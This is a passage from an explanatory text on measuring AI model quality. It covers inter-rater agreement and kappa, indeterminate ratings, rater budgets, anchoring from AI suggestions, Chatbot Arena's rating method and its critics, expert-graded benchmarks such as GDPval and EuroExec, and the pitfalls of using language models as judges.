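They agree on 90 replies, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. But each of them says "safe" 90% of the time. If they handed out labels at those rates without reading anything, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is therefore 0.82. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieve:

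κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

The figure of 0.44 is a useful warning, because the raters agreed on only five of the 15 replies that at least one of them labelled unsafe. "90% agreement" would badly mislead anyone using the labels to find unsafe replies.

Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how the raters behave. If the raters had agreed on 45 safe and 45 unsafe replies and split the other ten evenly, observed agreement would still be 0.90, but chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80. This makes it risky to compare kappas across datasets. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its coders agreed 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. On questions with several options they agreed only 69% of the time, but kappa was 0.52, because people are less likely to match by chance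 when they have more options.

Kappa also doesn't identify the cause of disagreement. Two careless raters could produce the table above, as could two careful raters who define "unsafe" differently. A reader would at least need to see the raters' instructions to tell these cases apart.

Researchers often don't report what instructions they gave raters or whether the raters agreed. Mei and colleagues manually reviewed 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long AI-written text. Only around half included the guidelines for raters or justified their choice of qualities to rate. More than half did not report whether the raters agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements, according to an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times by the engineer Spurthi Tallam.

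Papers probably reported agreement less often in the past. *Evaluation of Text Generation* cites a review in which 18% of 135 papers analyzed agreement, and *LongEval* (2023) found that 12 of 44 papers on summarizing long documents reported it. These surveys covered different kinds of papers, so they don't show a precise trend. Mei and colleagues note that a paper may not need an agreement figure if its raters settled their differences by discussion, but they also gave credit for *any* information on a point, however thin.

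### Items with more than one reasonable rating

An item is indeterminate when more than one rating of it is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study how such items affect the choice of an AI judge. Evaluators usually have people and several candidate judges rate the same items, then choose the judge that agrees best with the people.

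In most such studies, raters have to pick one option, which Guerdan and colleagues call *forced choice*. Raters can instead select every option they consider reasonable, which gives a *response set*. Given the options "toxic" and "not toxic", a rater may consider either one or both reasonable, but forced choice reduces these three possible opinions to two answers.

Their model of forced choice has three parts. Let θ* be the shares of raters who would give each response set if they worked carefully. A matrix E describes how slips change those sets, and a matrix F describes how raters pick one option when they have to. The shares O that the evaluator observes are

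O = F(Eθ*).

Suppose there are no slips, and that 30% of raters consider only "toxic" reasonable, 20% only "not toxic", and 50% both. If four fifths of the undecided raters choose "toxic" when they have to pick, the evaluator sees

0.30 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.70,

or 70% "toxic". A population in which 70% of people firmly say "toxic" and 30% firmly say "not toxic" would give the same result. Without knowing F, the evaluator can't tell the two populations apart.

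Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced choices can therefore favor the worse judge. Imagine 100 replies, 60 clear and 40 indeterminate. When the raters have to choose, they call all 40 indeterminate replies toxic. Judge A classifies every reply as the raters do, but when it has to choose, it calls those 40 not toxic. Judge B gets ten of the clear replies wrong. It also classifies the 40 indeterminate replies as indeterminate, and calls them toxic when it has to choose.

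| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with raters' forced choices | 60% | 90% |
| Agreement with raters' response sets | 100% | 90% |

The usual procedure chooses Judge B, even though B makes real mistakes, all on clear replies, and Judge A makes none. Whether this does harm depends on how people use the judge. Suppose a company removes a reply only when "toxic" is the sole reasonable rating. Judge A's forced choices lead to the right decision on all 100 replies, and Judge B's on only 50. If the company instead removes anything that could reasonably count as toxic, the forced choices lead to the right decision on 60 replies with A and 90 with B. When both judges give response sets, A leads to the right decision on every reply under either policy, and B leads to the wrong one on ten.

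An early version of the paper tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for indeterminacy. A later version covers eight models and 11 rating tasks. When the models rated the fluency of summaries, one standard agreement measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in that estimate. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, two measures that could have conflicted picked the same judge.

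These models are old now, but the problem lies in how evaluators choose between judges, so newer models won't necessarily remove it. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the datasets in the later version contain only forced choices and nobody knows which response sets the human raters would have given. Guerdan and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about those sets, based on how the AI judges handled doubtful items. Their results show that the usual method can fail badly under plausible conditions, but not how often it does.

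The simplest remedy is a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, evaluators can collect response sets, though considering every option takes raters more effort than picking one. In the experiments, 100 paired ratings, each with a forced choice and a response set, were enough to estimate how raters choose when in doubt, and judges selected this way were almost as good as those selected with complete information. The method doesn't cover ratings on a continuous scale, such as factuality from 1 to 100.

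Response sets also give some indication of why raters disagree. If most raters select both options, the item or the instructions are probably ambiguous. If half select only "toxic" and half only "not toxic", they may have different values, or each half may have missed the other reading.

### More items or more raters

Evaluators with money for 1,000 ratings can have one person rate each of 1,000 items or ten people rate each of 100. The better choice depends on what they want to estimate.

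Suppose they want only a model's average score. Let N be the number of items and K the number of raters per item, so that the budget is B = NK. Scores vary between items with variance σ_i², and between raters of the same item with variance σ_r². If the ratings of an item are otherwise independent, the variance of the average is

σ_i²/N + σ_r²/(NK) = (Kσ_i² + σ_r²)/B.

For a fixed number of ratings, the error in the average score is smallest when each item is rated only once. A second rating of the same item reduces only the error from differences between raters, while rating a new item also reduces the error from differences between items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in machine translation, where studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable results than studies with two ratings each on half as many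 documents.

One rating per item can't show how much people disagree about that item, and three ratings show little. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic and 40% wouldn't, three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time, which makes a contested comment look clear. Ten raters will be unanimous less than 1% of the time.

In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology built a simulator to examine this trade-off. It imitates the rating patterns in five real datasets on toxicity, chatbot safety and offensiveness across cultures. According to The Decoder, the simulator generates results for two models, one of them worse by a controlled amount, and the researchers tested thousands of combinations of item numbers and raters per item to see which reliably detect the difference. Reliable results that reflected the range of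 opinion generally needed more than ten raters per item, and around 1,000 ratings in total were often enough if they were divided well between the number of items and the number of raters for each.

The best way to divide the rating budget between items and raters depended on the metric. Many items with a few raters each worked best for accuracy, which credits a model for matching the majority label. Total variation, which compares the whole distribution of ratings, needed fewer items with many more raters each. If 60% of people call a comment toxic and a model predicts that 95% would, the model is correct under accuracy but has a total variation error of 35 percentage points. Total variation also needed the smallest overall budget in these experiments. Korn and Welty (2026) present the method in *Building better AI benchmarks* as a way for benchmark builders to plan that budget.

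Ten ratings per item is a rough minimum, and some estimates are much higher. In simulations based on seven datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible than collecting fewer on the same total budget. In practice, each rater labels many items, so one unusually strict rater can lower scores across the whole dataset. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took this into account, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset, and from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations.

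*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* warns that even a large sample of raters may not represent the population it should.

### Raters who see an AI's suggestion first

Labels cost less to collect when an AI model suggests each one and a person reviews it. Raters often agree more when they work this way, but part of the extra agreement may come from seeing the same suggestion.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affect human labelling, using 410 paid online workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 vaccines and local resources. Workers marked which of seven themes, such as vaccine hesitancy, applied to each quote. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. A control group worked without help. The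 other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text labelled as from AI, or as answers already highlighted on the screen.

Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer, with group averages of 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds in the control group, although they also answered an extra question about whether the suggestions were useful. They felt more confident about their answers, and their labels moved significantly towards the model's. When Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels as the answer key, the measured performance of the language models rose significantly.

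Suppose a model labels 100 quotes and independent raters agree with it on 70. Another group sees the model's labels first and agrees on 85. The model's measured accuracy is 15 points higher with the second group, even though its labels are the same.

The suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would have missed, so some of the new labels may have been better. The experiment can't rule this out, because the task has several plausible answers and the control group's labels aren't ground truth. Workers failed 11.6% of the questions that checked their understanding, and having suggestions didn't significantly change that rate. But those questions used quotes on which earlier raters had mostly agreed, so the result is weak evidence about the contested quotes. A further experiment could show some raters plausible suggestions that differ from the model's. If raters followed those just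 as readily, it would be unlikely that the suggestions changed labels by helping people notice missed themes.

Labels made with AI suggestions are no longer an independent check on the model, whether or not the suggestions improve their quality. A team that uses AI suggestions for most of its labelling can still have people rate the evaluation items without seeing any suggestions.

### Removing disagreement or reporting it

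Researchers differ over how to handle the remaining disagreement between raters, and many treat it as noise to remove. *Evaluation of Text Generation* points out that high agreement generally means the task is well defined and raters notice the differences consistently, while low agreement can mean the task is poorly defined. Rewriting the instructions and training the raters can therefore improve a study, and removing the disagreement leaves one label per item, which is easy to use.

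However, a team can also raise agreement by dropping contested items or training all raters to take the same side. Its benchmark then leaves out the cases where people most need guidance, or presents one group's values as the correct answer. *Evaluation of Text Generation* reports an argument that the highest possible agreement may be the wrong goal because language is so varied.

Other researchers would report the whole distribution of ratings, an approach known as perspectivism. This preserves the difference between a comment that everyone calls toxic and one that 60% call toxic. It costs more because each item needs many raters, and careless errors can look like differences of opinion. If raters fail 11.6% of basic checks, as they did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, a 10% minority on some item may consist entirely of people who misread it.

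Someone also has to choose a cutoff for acting on a distribution of ratings. If 40% of raters call a comment toxic, it will stay up on a site that removes comments when 50% of raters call them toxic, but not on one that removes them at 30%. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cutoff as a policy decision. Majority voting sets it at one half, usually without any argument for that choice.

Knowing why the raters disagree makes it easier to choose between these approaches. The raters can rate some of the items again after a break, which will reveal many of the slips. They can then rate the items with clearer instructions, and if they disagree less, ambiguity was probably a large part of the cause. Any disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to reflect values, though it could also come from a shared blind spot or a gap in knowledge.

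In the Hindustan Times piece, Tallam would handle each cause of disagreement separately. A reviewer who missed a date should correct the rating. A rubric that omits something essential needs an update, and earlier batches need another review. But some reviewers may want a customer service bot to refund an unhappy buyer immediately, while others want it to try fixing the product first. She thinks the company should decide that, since it is a question of business policy. A majority vote among that day's contractors would be an odd way to settle it. The company should still keep the original ratings, because they are its best evidence of how many customers might dislike the policy.

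## Human preference as a measure of quality

Suppose a man asks two chatbots to draft a speech for his sister's wedding. There is no answer key, and he knows things that no outside grader does, such as what his sister finds funny and how long the guests will listen. If he reads both drafts carefully and picks the second, his choice is probably the best evidence anyone will get that it suits the occasion better. Anyone who overruled him would need another standard for a good wedding speech, and it is hard to see where that standard would come from.

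This case for preference depends on him being informed. He would notice if a draft got his sister's university wrong, but would be much less likely to spot a wrong threshold in a reply about inheritance tax.

Choosing between two drafts is easier than scoring one. To give a draft seven out of ten, a grader needs some idea of what a seven is, and one grader's seven may be another's five. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for collecting choices instead of scores. The website it describes, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, lets a visitor type any request and shows answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names.

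Votes from the site suggest that people's standards rose while their choices between models stayed fairly steady. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that did not change. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, the year with most of the data.

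Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a model. Let q_A and q_B be the quality the voter sees in each answer, and r the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter rejects both answers when the larger of q_A and q_B is below r, so a rise in r produces more rejections. Choosing A only requires that q_A > q_B, whatever the value of r. The data don't include the text of the requests, so harder requests may account for some of the rise in rejections, although it persisted after the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty.

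A comparison doesn't show whether the winner is any good. If two wedding speeches are both dreadful, one can still win.

### From votes to a ranking

The obvious way to rank models is by the share of votes they win, but this is unfair to a model that mostly meets strong opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating and predicts the result of any match from the difference. In the form familiar from Elo ratings in chess, the probability that A beats B is

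P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points corresponds to 76%, and equal ratings to 50%.

A computer finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models can be compared without a direct match, as long as a chain of other matches connects them. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

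Only differences between ratings affect the predictions. Adding 300 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,500 is not by itself a measure of how good a model is.

### What a single scale hides

The formula assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every match, which can be false even when each voter is consistent. Suppose three voters rank three models like this:

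| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A | B | C |
| Voter 2 | B | C | A |
| Voter 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each model therefore beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, winning three votes out of six. With the best-fitting Bradley–Terry ratings, each model's predicted total of wins always equals its actual total, and here equal ratings achieve this. The formula scores all three models equally and predicts an even split in every match, although every match splits two to one.

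Three thousand voters with the same preferences would produce the same equal scores, with much smaller margins of error. Chiang and colleagues point out that their margins remain valid in large samples even if the formula doesn't describe the votes correctly, so a narrow margin is no evidence that a single scale fits. Finding a cycle requires looking at the results of each pair separately.

A cycle also makes the ranking depend on which models are included, even if nobody's opinion of them changes. If the site retired C, A would lead B by 120 points. If it retired B instead, C would lead A by 120 points.

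Like an index of benchmarks, a single score averages over very different skills. Chiang and colleagues used an AI judge to compare GPT-4 with an open model, Llama-2-70b-chat, on 30 requests per topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3% of the time on film recommendations.

### Preferring, checking and being right

A vote records which answer someone prefers at the time. They might prefer the other answer after checking both, and that answer might still be wrong. For the wedding speech, the first choice, the choice after checking and the best answer are usually the same. For the question about inheritance tax, a voter may first choose the clearer reply, then switch after finding an official page that contradicts it, and still be wrong because the page is out of date.

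Chiang and colleagues measured part of the effect of checking answers by having Berkeley graduate students regrade a random sample of matches. The students did not know which model was which, and they fact-checked the answers with a search engine, spending three to five minutes on each match. Their verdicts agreed with the original votes in 73% to 83% of cases, and with each other in 79% to 90%. The researchers attribute the difference between these rates mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and most of the disagreement between students to requests with no true answer.

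Checking also widened the measured gap between the models. Ordinary voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b 81.2% of the time, while the two students who checked preferred it 89.4% and 86.9% of the time. Treated as simple win rates, these percentages correspond to Elo leads of about 250 points for the voters and 330 to 370 for the students. The ordinary voters ranked the two models correctly but understated the gap between them.

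The students didn't write the requests and had to guess what the voters wanted, so their verdicts only approximate what the voters would have said after checking. The verdicts may also be wrong, because a search engine won't settle every factual question and some answers are too hard even for experts to check.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters respond to an answer's style as well as its content. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, asked why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when people's experience suggested otherwise. The ranking changed when the group adjusted for length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type). The group concluded that style strongly affects a model's position.

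The adjustment adds a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula. For length alone, it replaces the rating difference R_A − R_B with

R_A − R_B + β(L_A − L_B),

where L is the length of each answer and the votes themselves determine β, the value of each extra word in rating points. Suppose A wins 64% of its votes against B, and A's answers are usually 200 words longer. If the votes as a whole suggest that 200 extra words are worth 60 points, A's adjusted lead is 40 points. At equal length, A would be expected to win about 56% of the time.

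*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to an AI judge by estimating which output the judge would prefer if both had the same length. This raised the correlation between the judge's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, which suggests that the judge had favoured long answers more than human voters did.

Later adjustments cover more than length and layout. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) added the number of emoji and five levels of tone, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

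These adjustments are reliable only if style and substance can be separated in existing votes. A medical reply may be longer because it includes a necessary warning, and an adjustment for length will then remove some of the credit it earned for that warning. Similarly, a positive tone may simply accompany better answers, as noted in the post on tone. An experiment that showed different voters the same content with and without formatting would be more convincing. Even a perfect adjustment would only describe how people would vote if the answers had the same style, but users have to read answers at the length the model actually writes.

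### Chatbot Arena and its critics

By 2025 Chatbot Arena had become the best-known ranking of chatbots, which gave companies a reason to prepare their models for it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data from about two million matches and reported that some companies could test many unreleased versions of a model under false names, then publish only the score they chose. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

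Choosing the highest score exaggerates quality even when the versions are equally good. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the higher-scoring of two identical versions will score on average about 6 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 20 points too high. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two.

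The operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error on those two ratings, roughly 20 points each way, overlap. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two results that differ by chance will publish the higher one.

The operators have a better case about the size of the effect. The critics' simulations showed gains of 50 to 100 points, but the paper is inconsistent, giving about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. LMArena objects that these gains depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the critics chose themselves. It estimates the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, equivalent to winning 51.6% of matches instead of 50%, and says the bias shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

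New votes remove the benefit of luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's visitors like best. LMArena considers this a good thing, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is reasonable if the score is meant to measure what Arena's visitors prefer, but less so if readers take it as a measure of general quality, because a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to those visitors' tastes much more closely than a company with one. Chiang and colleagues expected the visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers interested in language models.

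Singh and colleagues also argue that large companies receive more of the site's data, which they can use for training. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much human votes would change. The experiment is still decent evidence that a model can improve on Arena's kind of question without becoming much better in general.

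The critics also found that the site had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Removing models can change the order of those that remain, as the example of the cycle shows.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which had submitted models to the site and thought it showed them too rarely. The site has since become a large business, and Arena reports annualized revenue of $100 million and more than 82 million votes.

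The site has adopted some of the critics' proposals. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of April 2026, commits the site to publishing a list of retired models and requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is listed. Companies may still test several versions anonymously and see the results privately. If they release one, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which corrects for versions that scored well by luck. The critics' first recommendation was that companies publish the scores of the versions they drop, and the policy doesn't require this.

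Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, which gives the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena also introduced rankings by reward models trained on millions of votes in July 2026. These rankings are quicker to produce, but a reward model that predicts voters well will also predict their mistakes.

### Asking experts

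Experts who take their time should notice more than a visitor who votes after a quick read. In OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts compare AI work with that of another professional. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks include producing legal memos, spreadsheets and slides, and take an expert about seven hours on average.

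The published results cover 220 of these tasks. Graders from the same occupation saw the request, any supporting files and the unlabelled work, then ranked the results. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested in 2025, matched or beat the human's work in 47.6% of comparisons. The grading was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

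To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

so a tie and a win count as half in agreement. Experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time on this measure. Two people flipping coins would score 50%, so expertise leaves a lot of room for differences of opinion. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, but it did less well on the work of OpenAI's stronger models, and OpenAI still recommends human experts.

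A win rate also treats every loss as equally bad, although an employer would care much more about a wrong diagnosis than a dull slide. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with "catastrophic" alone making up roughly 3%. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's work.

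Style matters to experts too, sometimes for good reason. Telling GPT-5 to check its work and layout raised its win rate by five percentage points and eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. Some of the gain may have come from fewer factual mistakes. But a client can't use a report covered in black squares, so adjusting a ranking for formatting would hide a real fault.

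*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, August 2026) combines preference with stated standards. For the paper, 47 experts wrote 413 questions about business decisions in Europe, each with a checklist of five to ten things a good answer should contain. Two experts graded each anonymous answer against the checklist, scored it from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, and ranked all the answers by preference. An answer "solved" a question if it met at least 60% of the checklist and its average score was at least 3.

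| | Questions solved | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert (33 questions) | 92.4% | 74.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 22.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 7.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.1% | 5.0% |
| Mistral Large | 18.4% | 5.7% |

Arnal and colleagues conclude that the models fall well short of professional standards, but the study's design exaggerates the gap. The people who wrote the questions and checklists also wrote the human answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. They also had to rewrite each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller AI model met no more than 60% of the checklist. The questions are therefore harder for AI than a random sample of executive decisions. A fairer comparison would have experts answer questions that a colleague had written.

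The order of the models is more reliable than the gap between models and people. Individual experts often disagreed, and their preference rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34. Ignoring ties, this means that two experts put a pair of answers in the same order about 67% of the time. Agreement was slightly higher on the checklist, at 0.43. Much of this disagreement averages out over 413 questions, and each model's average score differed significantly from that of the model ranked just below it. The ten strictest and ten most lenient experts produced much the same order, although the strict experts barely separated the top two models.

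An AI judge agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with each other, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.51. But it scored the best models higher than the experts did and the worst ones lower. An AI judge can therefore agree with experts about the order of models and still exaggerate the differences between them.

### What an expert panel costs

The time needed to collect expert preferences limits what anyone can learn from them. GDPval uses nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes a little over an hour, so evaluating one model takes more than 2,000 hours of professional time. The EuroExec panel spent more than 4,000 hours on six models. Because it had only ten finance experts, its preferences may reflect those ten people's training and habits as much as they reflect European finance.

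The significance tests in EuroExec show that the order would probably hold for other questions of the same kind graded by the same sort of panel. The worry remains because they don't show how a different panel would grade, and Arnal and colleagues accept that new experts would produce different numbers. Agreement between strict and lenient members is reassuring, but all of them passed the same company's selection process.

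New models make the problem worse. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records results for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026, two months after EuroExec appeared without it. By the time an evaluator wants to add such a model, the original experts may no longer be available. If a new panel grades only the new model and gives it a higher score, the model may be better or the panel may be more generous.

A new panel could regrade some of the old answers alongside the new ones. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on Arena's votes, using unchanged models to estimate how much voters' standards had shifted. Correcting for that shift cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 percentage points a month to 0.19. An expert panel would have far fewer judgements, so its correction would be less precise. Regrading old answers would also leave the panel less time to grade the new model.

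## How AI models serve as judges, and where they err

Evaluators who can't afford an expert panel for every new model often use an AI judge instead. A program puts the request and the answers into a fixed prompt, sends it to the judge and reads the verdict from the reply.

### The judging procedure

Here is a short invented prompt for a pairwise comparison.

> A customer wrote: "The tracking page says 'delivered', but my parcel isn't here. What should I do?" Decide which of the two replies below is more helpful and accurate. Don't let their order or length affect your decision. Explain your reasoning briefly, then write A, B or TIE on the last line.
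>
> Reply A: Please check with your neighbours. If it hasn't turned up by Friday, tell us and we'll send another.
>
> Reply B: We're so sorry! Parcels do sometimes go missing, and we know how frustrating that is.

The judge might return this verdict.

> Reply A gives the customer two practical steps. Reply B is sympathetic but doesn't help them find or replace the parcel.
>
> A

The program records a win for A. The judge couldn't check whether the shop replaces missing parcels, so it may have rewarded a promise the shop won't keep.

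In single scoring, the judge rates one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off between single scoring and comparing answers in pairs. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 comparisons per question, while single scoring takes 20 ratings. But single scores may miss small differences between answers, and they are likely to shift more than comparison results when the evaluator changes the judge.

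Single scores can also be unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges score the same responses ten times each, with some randomness in word choice. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. On a five-point scale, one Llama model gave both responses the same score in 42.5% of pairs and gave the response GPT-4 judged better a higher score in 50.1%.

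Girrbach and colleagues reduce both problems by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the weighted score is 7.4. If the probabilities for another answer are 0.9 and 0.1, its score is 7.1, although the judge would most often write "7" for both. Weighted scores did as well as ordinary ones or better on most comparisons, but many companies don't let customers see the probabilities.

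Evaluators usually ask for the reasoning before the verdict, because a model writes its reply in order and an explanation written afterwards can't affect the decision. Zheng and colleagues tested a stronger version, in which GPT-4 solved the problem itself before judging. They used ten mathematics questions and had GPT-4 judge each pair of answers twice, swapping their order. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 judgments with the ordinary prompt and in 6 of 20 when it solved the problem first. GPT-4 correctly calculated one bookshop bill as $280 when asked separately, but as a judge it added 100, 90 and 90 and got $295, the wrong total given in one of the answers.

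Later results are mixed on whether AI judges grade better when they reason before giving a verdict. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), reasoning first was the best single technique for three models on items designed to mislead a judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found no general benefit across ten datasets.

To limit the effect of order, evaluators can ask for the verdict twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, recording a tie otherwise. Randomizing the order requires only one verdict per comparison and balances out the effect over many comparisons, but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. In *Judging the Judges*, however, swapping lowered three models' accuracy on the misleading items by 6.5 to 11.1 percentage points, possibly because a tie counts as a mistake when one answer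 is clearly right.

Evaluators can also use a panel of models and take the majority verdict or the average score. As with human raters, this helps if the judges make different mistakes, but AI judges often make the same ones.

### The result that persuaded the field

Zheng and colleagues drew their main evidence from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing and mathematics. They collected answers from six models and about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4's choice matched a person's 85% of the time, while two people's choices matched 81% of the time.

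This was persuasive because people agreed with each other only 81% of the time, so it seemed unreasonable to demand more from a machine, and GPT-4 was much faster and cheaper than another graduate student. GPT-4 also explained its verdicts. When people who had voted differently saw its judgement, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some may have noticed a real mistake in their own vote, while others may have just followed the suggestion, as workers did in Schroeder and colleagues' labelling experiment.

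However, matching the agreement between people doesn't show that a judge is as good as a person. Suppose that on every question, 90% of people prefer the same answer. Two people will then agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a random person 90% of the time, so typical tastes are enough to beat the human figure. Now imagine a judge that picks the majority's favourite except on history questions, a tenth of the test, where it always picks the other answer. It will agree with people

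0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

of the time, exactly as often as another person would, even though its verdicts on history are worse than useless.

The 85% also depends on which comparisons are included. When ties are included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement was nearly 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were close. Someone choosing between the current leading models will mostly be comparing close pairs. The votes also record preferences, so even perfect agreement would not show that the preferred answers were correct.

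### Consistent but wrong

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers, including leading models from early 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. It used MT-Bench and two other benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench. JudgeBench labels which answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

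On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with people was 79% to 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The fall was between 33.8 and 41.3 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, but this can explain only a small part. If ties, wins and losses are equally common, chance agreement is one third, and correcting 85% for it gives

(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) ≈ 0.78.

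The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them. Under the same assumption about chance, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all comparisons, almost the same as GPT-4's 66% in 2023. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from ties, but it is still a good reason to doubt that judges and people reach the same verdict 85% of the time.

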